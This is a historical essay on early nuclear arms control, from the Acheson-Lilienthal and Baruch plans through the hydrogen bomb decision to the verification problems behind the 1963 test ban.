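Control inside the United States was an easier problem because Congress could settle it with a vote, but it still took ten months of argument. In October 1945 the army's supporters introduced a bill that would have given military officers a large role. Most of the younger atomic scientists campaigned against it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. President Truman signed McMahon's version on 1 August 1946.

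The Act quickly settled who in America controlled the bomb. It gave the bombs, the factories and all fissionable material to a commission of five civilians, which took over from the army at the start of 1947. Only the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. When military leaders asked for custody of the stockpile in 1948, Truman refused.

Congress created a category called restricted data, which covered everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone discovered it, unless the commission chose to release it. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death. Congress also prohibited exchanging information with any other country on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards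 existed.

Much of the harm from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 fell on Britain. Britain had moved its bomb scientists into the American project during the war, and in a secret agreement of September 1944 Roosevelt had promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about that promise, and the Act ended most of the collaboration. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a British bomb. They had other motives, including prestige, but the American law strengthened the case for an independent program. The Act's secrecy rules were mainly supposed to hold back the Soviet Union, which had already obtained a great deal of information through its spies.

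Secrecy also misled American policymakers, even before the Act wrote it into law. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 whose drafters assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had around seven. Officials who overestimated the arsenal so badly were also likely to overestimate what the United States would lose by bargaining it away.

The domestic fight over the bill also hindered international control. Scientists were the most effective supporters of international control, but in 1946 they put far more work into the bill than into studying their government's plans for the United Nations. Republicans and conservatives who had sided with the military on the bill tended to follow it in opposing international control. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch as negotiator largely because he needed someone they would accept.

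### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it the next month. To prepare an American proposal for the commission, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants on 23 January 1946. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and dam-building agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They toured the bomb plants and finished their report in 52 days. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what people soon called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

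The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check compliance. They gave up because nuclear power and bombs require nearly the same mines, refineries and plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium. A government could run all of these legally and be most of the way to a weapon, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

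Inspectors would also need to watch every point on the path to a bomb, because no single point was reliable enough to watch on its own. One uranium enrichment plant of the kind at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing and suspecting others. Less able ones would fall behind the people they were watching, and an inspector cannot look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. Every government would also go on competing for uranium, and fear that a rival was cheating would give it a reason to cheat as well.

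The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, turning them into uranium-235 or plutonium of sufficient quality and quantity, and making the weapon. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on all three. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the enrichment plants, the large reactors that make plutonium, and the stockpiles. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives.

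Countries and companies could do the rest under license, including using radioactive materials in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building power stations. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured", meaning mixed with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was misguided and that people could plausibly have seen this at the time.

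The plan depended on uranium being indispensable. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium, so whoever controlled uranium could control the bomb. The consultants did not expect anyone to achieve fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a hydrogen device less than seven years later. Their plan would still have covered hydrogen bombs, which need a fission explosion to ignite them. The consultants also tried to keep the rules from going out of date. The Authority would do its own weapons research so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers, and it would keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work.

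International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended, and inspectors would only have to find out whether it existed. A secret program would need its own mines, refineries, plants and reactors, and the consultants thought nobody could hide an effort of that size.

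The consultants accepted that no international guard could stop a government from sending soldiers to seize an Authority plant on its territory. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those inside its borders, its rivals would have similar ones inside theirs. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the rivals would have time to respond while the offender was still making bombs.

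Baruch later estimated that time at twelve months, or less if the offender had prepared in secret. A country starting from nothing would need several years. So the plan would have brought every host country closer to a bomb, including the Soviet Union, which had no large reactors or enrichment plants in 1946. In return, the other countries would have received a clear signal when a country began the last stage.

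### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but reduced what it would own, leaving room for private companies in mining and refining. His larger change was to add enforcement, which Lilienthal's group had deliberately not addressed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He also insisted that the five permanent members of the Security Council, who could normally veto any UN sanction, have no veto in atomic cases.

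Removing the veto would have had little practical value. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would break down. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, added that other countries would then be free to respond as they wished, including by going to war, with or without the Security Council's approval. But the veto mattered a great deal to the Soviet government because the United States and its allies had a majority on the Council. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

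The order of the plan's steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the whole system was working, with punishments in place. An early step would be a complete survey of the world's uranium. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

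Barnard and colleagues had proposed this order before Baruch did. They also wanted the Authority to start with raw materials, and they left open when America should stop making bombs. They thought the timetable could be negotiated without affecting whether the finished system worked. They were right about that, but the two governments never agreed on how to reach the finished system.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention prohibiting the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing weapons within three months after it took effect. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, he wanted countries to consider how to enforce the convention only afterwards.

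| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous work | International authority, as owner | International authority, as owner or manager, with looser control of mining | National governments |
| When American bombs go | Late, at a date to be negotiated | After the control system is fully working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Not specified | Set penalties, with no veto | National criminal law, and UN sanctions subject to veto |

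On 31 July, Gromyko told a committee of the UN commission that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could not guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*). Lilienthal's group had also concluded that inspection alone would not be enough, but it proposed international ownership of the dangerous plants, while Gromyko proposed relying on cooperation between governments. His plan would have immediately disarmed the United States, the only nuclear power, and left it to trust that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

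### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the talks

By then, neither the American nor the Soviet government expected much from the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Americans had lost whatever hope they once had and continued mainly for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted the publicity, and hoped to learn about the American program. In the autumn, a committee of scientists from the commission's member states, including the Soviet Union, found no technical reason why control could not work, but the diplomats were no closer to an agreement.

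At the end of December the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Despite the majority, this was a defeat for the plan, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, traces the later negotiations through a second report in September 1947, a third in May 1948 that admitted a stalemate, and the suspension of talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

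The proposal lag lasted only months, but the rivals had accepted no binding limit when the talks stopped, 51 months after Hiroshima. The agreement lag lasted almost fourteen more years.

### Whether there was a window of opportunity

A window of opportunity is a limited period in which governments can reach an agreement that later becomes impossible or much harder to reach. 1946 was a missed chance in this sense only if control was practical then and there was at least one set of terms that every necessary government preferred to having no agreement.

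In 1946 international control was about as practical as it would ever be. The United States had all the bombs and all the plants that could make more. People everywhere had seen what the weapon did, and the war had made them unusually willing to consider radical ideas. It is much less clear that any terms would have satisfied both the American and Soviet governments.

The evidence about Stalin suggests that no proposal for international control would have won Soviet agreement. The historian David Holloway draws on Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. Foreign Minister Molotov then suggested adding a call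 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved it within two days. Holloway cautions that this care over the Soviet position does not show that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or desirable. The inspection bodies would also have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. This is a late recollection, and Gromyko was defending his own part in the talks, but Stalin did keep the bomb program going at full speed throughout the negotiations.

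There were obstacles on the American side as well. Many officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw little harm in waiting. Verification was a problem for both sides. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bomber crews where to find the Soviet plants. The two countries also could not have disarmed as equals. Even if the United States had destroyed all its bombs, its engineers would have known how to build more, and in a race to rearm they would have started years ahead.

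Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes that removing one would not have changed the result. They doubt that better-informed or better-organized policymaking would have helped. In their view, success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, military equality between the two powers or far less conflict over Europe. They also mention coercion, which the military writer George Eliot favored in 1949. He wanted to make Moscow choose between the Baruch Plan and atomic attack.

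Their list of causes may slightly overstate the case because, as they acknowledge, the causes were connected. Mistrust made it harder to agree on the order of steps, and it made inspection more frightening and the bomb more attractive to both sides. Reducing mistrust early enough could have weakened several obstacles at once.

Critics of American policy have argued that better terms might have worked. Wu faults the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. They could have dropped the dispute over the veto, which was worth little to them, and set dates for giving up their bombs. They could even have stopped production during the talks. Production was so slow in 1946 that the sacrifice would have been small, though few of those involved knew that. Such offers would have tested Stalin's intentions and might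 have made his refusal more awkward, but they would not have removed his main reason for refusing, which was that he wanted a bomb.

Bohr's proposal is harder to rule out because Roosevelt and Churchill never tried it. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still fighting the same enemy, and Stalin had not yet ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported the American project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away little. He might have taken it as a sign of good faith, whereas by saying nothing his allies confirmed that they were hiding the bomb from him. But Stalin strongly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and there is little reason to think a frank conversation would have changed his mind. An agreement in 1944 was unlikely, but the Western allies would have lost very little if Stalin had refused.

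## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1954

The hydrogen bomb gave governments another chance to limit a nuclear weapon before it existed. Bohr's 1944 appeal was little more than a call for early talks. In October 1949 two American physicists suggested a more specific step, a mutual pledge not to build hydrogen bombs, and noted that the United States could probably detect a breach without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. No American official put the idea to Moscow in the three years before the first hydrogen device exploded.

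### The General Advisory Committee's report

The debate began with the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, which President Truman announced on 23 September. Most of the responses American officials considered were extensions of existing work, such as finding more uranium and building more fission bombs. But on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to pursue the "Super", as physicists called the hydrogen bomb, with as much money and talent as the wartime project if necessary. Senator McMahon and the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, also lobbied for it.

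The commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the commission to study ways to produce more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It also strongly supported "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

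The committee estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the Super within five years. Its members could not be more definite because they thought only a full-scale test, not calculations, could settle whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests. The committee also pointed out that a ship could deliver a far bigger Super than any aircraft could.

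No member favored an all-out program, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, recommended an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They thought that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that this danger outweighed any military advantage. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. Secretary of State Dean Acheson talked to both Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow it. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons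 for this hope.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the United States to combine its renunciation with an invitation to other countries to join a solemn pledge not to develop such weapons. Even without any control system, they wrote, the United States could very probably detect a test by another power.

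Their argument depended on the committee's technical finding. If nobody could trust a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, a government that wanted to cheat had to choose between a test and an unproven weapon. A test would scatter radioactive debris into the atmosphere, where other countries could collect it. The United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. If it caught the Soviet Union testing a Super, it could rely on its stockpile of atomic bombs while it built its own Super.

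The pledge required much less of the Soviet Union than the Baruch Plan had, but it let each side continue with theory and engineering until just before a test, so a country that broke the pledge might start with a lead. Fermi and Rabi also did not define the weapons they wanted to ban. Bundy later suggested a ban on any test whose thermonuclear reactions were large enough to enter the international atmosphere. A strict reading of that ban could also have ruled out the boosted bomb that Fermi, Rabi and the rest of the committee wanted to test in 1951.

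### Truman's decision of 31 January 1950

The five commissioners were also divided. Lilienthal, as chairman, forwarded their memorandum to Truman on 9 November (Lilienthal 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). They agreed that the weapon would probably take at least three years and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a comparable time. They also believed that the United States would detect the first Soviet test. Lilienthal and two others advised against going ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed.

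Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Lilienthal and Johnson disagreed so violently at the first meeting that Acheson put off another until he had negotiated a draft with each of them separately. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman their own paper, in which they argued that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable and that American restraint would not prevent one. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that their argument made good sense.

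On 31 January 1950 the three men brought Truman a two-page recommendation to proceed. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to an account that Bundy traces to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said there was no choice. He announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

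Bundy thinks Truman was right to reject a unilateral renunciation, but that it was the wrong question. He argues that nobody offered the president a test ban as a third possibility, which is slightly too strong. The commissioners' memorandum mentioned in one sentence that two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, wanted a renunciation conditional on a Soviet pledge, and it set out Dean and Strauss's plan to approach Moscow first. Truman therefore had a written outline of a mutual limit nearly three months before he decided. But he never received a study of how it would work, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

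Secrecy was one reason. The advisers agreed not to discuss their report, while supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied Congress and the Pentagon. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. When newspapers began to cover the subject in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate could start.

The history of the Baruch Plan also made it harder to propose anything more modest. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any less binding proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. By then Communist forces had won the civil war in China, the Soviet blockade of Berlin had recently ended, and few officials in Washington sought a bargain with Stalin.

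### The Teller-Ulam design and the panel of 1952

Truman had ordered a bomb that would not have worked. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the Super would need enormous amounts of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, to ignite. Even if it ignited, the fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it. Two years later, the physicist Hans Bethe concluded in a secret history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes this history and adds that scientists could have done the crucial calculations before Truman made his decision.

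Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found the missing step, which was to compress the fuel before igniting it. This changed many scientists' minds. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet", and Bethe, who had opposed the weapon, went to work on it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that few of the leading scientists had held a consistent position. Oppenheimer and Conant had endorsed work on the Super from 1947 until the Soviet atomic test, and Fermi changed his mind several times.

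In April 1952 Acheson set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, became its secretary, so he later wrote about the missed opportunity partly as a participant.

Bush revived the Fermi-Rabi idea in a shorter form. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans would not have to inspect Soviet territory to find out whether the Soviet government kept its word. He presented this as an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that the United States had been telling the world that disclosure and verification had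 to come before any disarmament. An agreement without inspectors, he argued, would suggest that these steps were unnecessary.

The panel also recommended postponing the test scheduled for November and seeking a ban on all thermonuclear tests. It argued that a successful explosion would show Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible and push their government to catch up. It also argued that the United States and its allies had more big cities to lose to such bombs than the Soviet Union did, and that the American lead in fission bombs was large enough to make a delay safe.

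Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor, argued against the ban. He thought the Soviet Union would use it to catch up and then break it, and that the United States might not always be able to detect tests from abroad. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett quickly dismissed the panel's proposal, which Truman never saw, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it.

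By then the proposal had almost no supporters in government. Oppenheimer and Conant had left the General Advisory Committee that summer, after opponents campaigned against Oppenheimer's reappointment. Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who had advised Truman against the bomb, was now planning how to exploit the test's psychological effect. The Defense Department wanted to go faster. William Foster, its acting secretary, wrote in a 1952 memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, that recent developments justified re-evaluating the whole effort.

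The test was not delayed by even two weeks. Truman did not want it to affect the presidential election on 4 November, but he would not order a postponement himself, and the commission's advisers thought a short wait would be too wasteful. The device exploded three days before the vote.

### The tests and the committee's forecast

The table lists the main tests in the development of the hydrogen bomb. The last row is the Soviet Union's first test of a bomb of the American type, which came 20 months after Bravo.

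| Date | Country | What it tested | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1951 | United States | George: a fission bomb igniting a small amount of fusion fuel. Item: a boosted fission bomb | Mostly from fission |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike: first device of the Teller-Ulam type, too big for any aircraft | About 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King: a very large pure fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
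| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | First Soviet bomb with fusion fuel, of a different design | A few hundred kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo: a Teller-Ulam design adaptable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet bomb of the Teller-Ulam type or similar | A few megatons |

The General Advisory Committee's forecast was good. Mike exploded three years and two days after the committee signed its report, almost exactly the commissioners' minimum of three years. Bravo, which contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and set off worldwide protests, came four years and four months after the report, so even a hydrogen bomb suitable for an aircraft arrived within the five years.

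The committee gave sensible odds that a concerted effort would succeed, but it was thinking of a design that failed. It had also expected that finding a working design might take many tests, and the first full-scale test succeeded. Bethe believed that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents", including the choice of one mechanism for the George test over two others. With slightly worse luck, the project might have spent the five years proving that the original Super was hopeless.

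The majority was less accurate about the Soviet Union. It said it was "by no means certain" that Soviet scientists would produce the weapon within ten years, but they did so in six. The commissioners had guessed that the two countries would need about the same time. That guess was more accurate for the partly thermonuclear Soviet bomb of 1953 than for the bomb of 1955.

### Whether the first test was a point of no return

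A point of no return is an event that permanently ends an opportunity, such as the chance to agree on a particular limit. Agreements on other limits may still be possible afterward. Bush thought the Mike test was a point of no return. He told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that it had ended the chance of the only kind of agreement he thought possible with the Soviet Union, a promise by both sides to make no more tests.

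There is a good argument for his view. Before November 1952 neither country had a working hydrogen device, so a ban on testing would have left both without one. After the Mike test, the same ban would have let the United States keep a proven design while stopping the Soviet Union from proving its own. No Soviet government was likely to accept that until its scientists had caught up. The explosion also showed that a hydrogen bomb could work, and a country unsure of that has less reason to spend heavily on building one.

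However, the test mattered less than this suggests if the chance had already passed. By the summer of 1952 American designers were confident in their new design, the military was expecting the weapon, and Bundy himself thinks Acheson was almost surely right that the program had too much momentum to stop. A proposal would have had much better prospects in 1950, when the old design was failing and the new one did not yet exist, because the United States would have been giving up very little.

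A ban after the Mike test could also have prevented further development. The Mike device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need about 18 months after a successful test before they could add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. A ban in 1953 would have stopped the Bravo test. After Bravo, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state seriously considered a moratorium on testing. Strauss, by then chairman of the commission, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, and Eisenhower gave up the idea in June 1954.

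After the Mike test, governments could no longer agree to leave the hydrogen bomb unproven. Such an agreement was attractive because it needed no inspectors and did not require either side to give up a weapon it already had. Later agreements could restrict tests or numbers of weapons, but the governments negotiating them already had hydrogen bombs and had built their military plans around them.

Postponement might have helped in a way the panel could not have predicted, because Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test, and the United States had a new president by then. But the Soviet program continued under the new leaders and tested its first bomb with fusion fuel that August.

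### What waiting would have cost

The physicist Herbert York, who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to estimate the risk of following the General Advisory Committee's advice. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) describes a scenario in which the United States renounced the Super in 1950 but kept improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union ignored the gesture. In this scenario, Soviet scientists would still have tested their partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. The United States would by then have had the King fission bomb, which was at least as powerful. After detecting the Soviet test, it would have started a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb.

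In what York calls the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. He estimates that the United States would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. It would have had faster computers than in 1950, more experience with boosted bombs and broader political support. So at worst it would have been about five months behind, and countries typically need years to build many weapons after a first test. The United States could also produce weapons faster and had a large stockpile of fission bombs.

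York considers a different outcome more likely. Without Mike, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed, and they would have had no American fallout to analyze. They might have taken until 1957 or 1958 to reach that design, and the United States would have tested its own device by then. He also sees a small chance that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could have agreed not to build such bombs. Both were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin had been.

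The claim about fallout is plausible but unproven. When fusion fuel explodes under strong compression, heavy atoms nearby absorb unusually many neutrons and leave distinctive products in the debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that competent scientists could have learned from these products that compression was the key. British scientists told him they had discovered it that way, from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the United States had shared with them. Bethe thought debris from Mike had probably helped the Soviet Union too, but said he could not prove it. Soviet equipment for collecting and analyzing debris may not have been good enough in 1952.

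Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Mike. York writes that both countries started high-priority programs in late 1949 or early 1950, after years of study. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 came only nine months after Mike and had a different design. In June 1952 the disarmament panel consulted a specialist on the Soviet Union. According to the minutes Bundy sent to the CIA in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952), the specialist saw no reason to postpone the American weapon and thought it clear that the Soviet Union would pursue such weapons in any case. This was only an informed opinion, but thirty years later Bundy also found no sign of Soviet hesitation.

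So American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb, though it might have delayed one by several years. York's estimate of the American risk is also somewhat optimistic. The George test was a response to the first Soviet atomic test, and Teller's part of the final design grew out of George. If the United States had abandoned the Super, it might not have run George, and it might not have been as lucky on a second attempt. But American scientists could have studied debris from the Soviet bomb, as the British did, so even with bad luck the United States would probably have lagged by only a few years.

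Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees about the politics. He argues that a president who had chosen to stay out of the race would have suffered terrible political damage when the Soviet Union appeared to break through. This is a strong objection to the majority's unconditional refusal, but a much weaker one to asking Moscow first. If Stalin had refused a ban on thermonuclear tests, Truman could have built the bomb and explained why. Asking would have delayed him by perhaps a few months in 1950, when his scientists were still working on a design that would fail.

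## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and what it limited

In April 1954, a month after the Bravo test, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru of India asked the nuclear powers to stop testing. Nine years and four months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which let them continue testing underground. By then the two superpowers had carried out more than 500 tests, about nine-tenths of them after Nehru's appeal.

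The obstacles changed over those nine years. Until 1958, Western governments mostly refused to discuss testing separately from wider disarmament. After that, the negotiators argued about how to detect small underground explosions.

### Bravo's fallout and Nehru's proposal

The Bravo bomb was almost twice as powerful as its designers expected. They had assumed one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel would contribute very little, but neutrons turned it into extra fusion fuel. The bomb exploded on a coral reef at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive material stuck to the pulverized coral, and the wind carried this ash much farther than the planners predicted, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a US State Department history.

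Ash fell for hours on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 80 miles from the explosion. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. People on nearby atolls also fell ill. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and by the summer of 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

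The largest explosions also threw fine debris into the stratosphere, where it could stay for a year or more before coming down over much of the world. The debris contained strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. The body treats strontium like calcium, so it passed through cows' milk into children's bones. In 1958 a citizens' group in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them, and the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Almost everyone on Earth received a dose of radiation from fallout, though each person's dose was small compared with natural radiation. Experts disagreed about how many cancers fallout would cause.

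Nehru wanted a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if limits on producing and stockpiling bombs had to wait. The House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954) record that he also called for full publicity about the bombs' effects, immediate private talks at the United Nations, and pressure from countries that had no bombs. India sent the proposal to the UN Disarmament Commission, which attached it to its *Fourth Report* (1954) without endorsing it.

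The standstill was a partial measure, an agreement that limits one activity but not the weapons themselves. The Baruch and Gromyko plans had tried to deal with the whole problem of atomic weapons. Governments can accept a partial measure more easily because it requires less of them, but it also removes less of the danger. Supporters usually hope that it will lead to further limits, and opponents often object because it might.

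### American objections in 1954 and 1955

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed forces, expected that a halt in testing would create pressure for more limits before anyone had agreed on inspection or general disarmament. In their memorandum of 30 April 1954, *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, they also predicted that the Soviet Union would evade a moratorium, deny the evidence and resume testing whenever it wanted. They believed the United States was ahead in hydrogen bombs, but that a halt might not protect that lead because Soviet scientists could catch up in theory and then break the agreement to test their designs.

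Testing was more important than this last argument implies. The General Advisory Committee had already warned that only a full-scale test could show whether a hydrogen bomb worked, so a halt in 1954 could have delayed the Soviet bomb of November 1955. In April 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers judged that a halt would keep the United States ahead for at least several years, nearly the opposite of the Joint Chiefs' conclusion. But a halt that favored the United States would have been less attractive to Moscow.

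American officials repeatedly considered a moratorium on nuclear tests and dropped the idea. *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a declassified list, starts in February 1954, before the Bravo test, when Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed considering a halt to large tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles raised a halt to hydrogen bomb tests with Eisenhower in April, then recommended against one in June. That October a British diplomat suggested proposing a moratorium to Moscow, expecting the Soviet government to refuse and the West to benefit from the publicity. The United States rejected this too, and Dulles persuaded the French premier not to propose a moratorium at the United Nations.

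Murray tried again in March 1955. Two months later, a group from several government departments concluded that the United States should accept a halt only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. Eisenhower had some sympathy for limits. According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, he responded to a secret briefing on the Mike test in 1952 by saying he saw no need to build enough destructive power to destroy everything. But he was unwilling to overrule his advisers.

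Nuclear tests were easier to detect in those years than they later became. In February 1955 the Labour politician John Strachey told the British prime minister that a ban would be "self-policing", a phrase he took from Oppenheimer, because scientists could detect nuclear explosions anywhere (Hansard, 1955). He was nearly right about the large atmospheric tests of the time. But in September 1957 the United States carried out the first test deep enough underground to contain all its debris, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier. After that, a complete ban needed a way to detect explosions that released nothing into the air, so the delay had made verification harder.

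### The Conference of Experts and the earthquake problem

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Before negotiating a treaty, the two sides asked scientists whether anyone could police one. Experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an article for American intelligence officers, Scoville describes the meeting as effectively between the Soviet Union and the West.

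The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air. Listening posts could pick up the sound of a one-kiloton explosion at altitudes up to 30 kilometers, and aircraft could collect radioactive debris. The only signal from a contained underground explosion was seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every seismometer should first record a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so seismometers in some directions first record a push and those in other directions a pull. Scientists can tell the two apart if enough seismometers record that first movement clearly. When an explosion is small or far away, background vibrations in the ground can hide the first movement.

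The experts therefore recommended a worldwide network. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, it would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships, from 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometers apart. Each land post would have about ten seismometers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that, even with this network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify.

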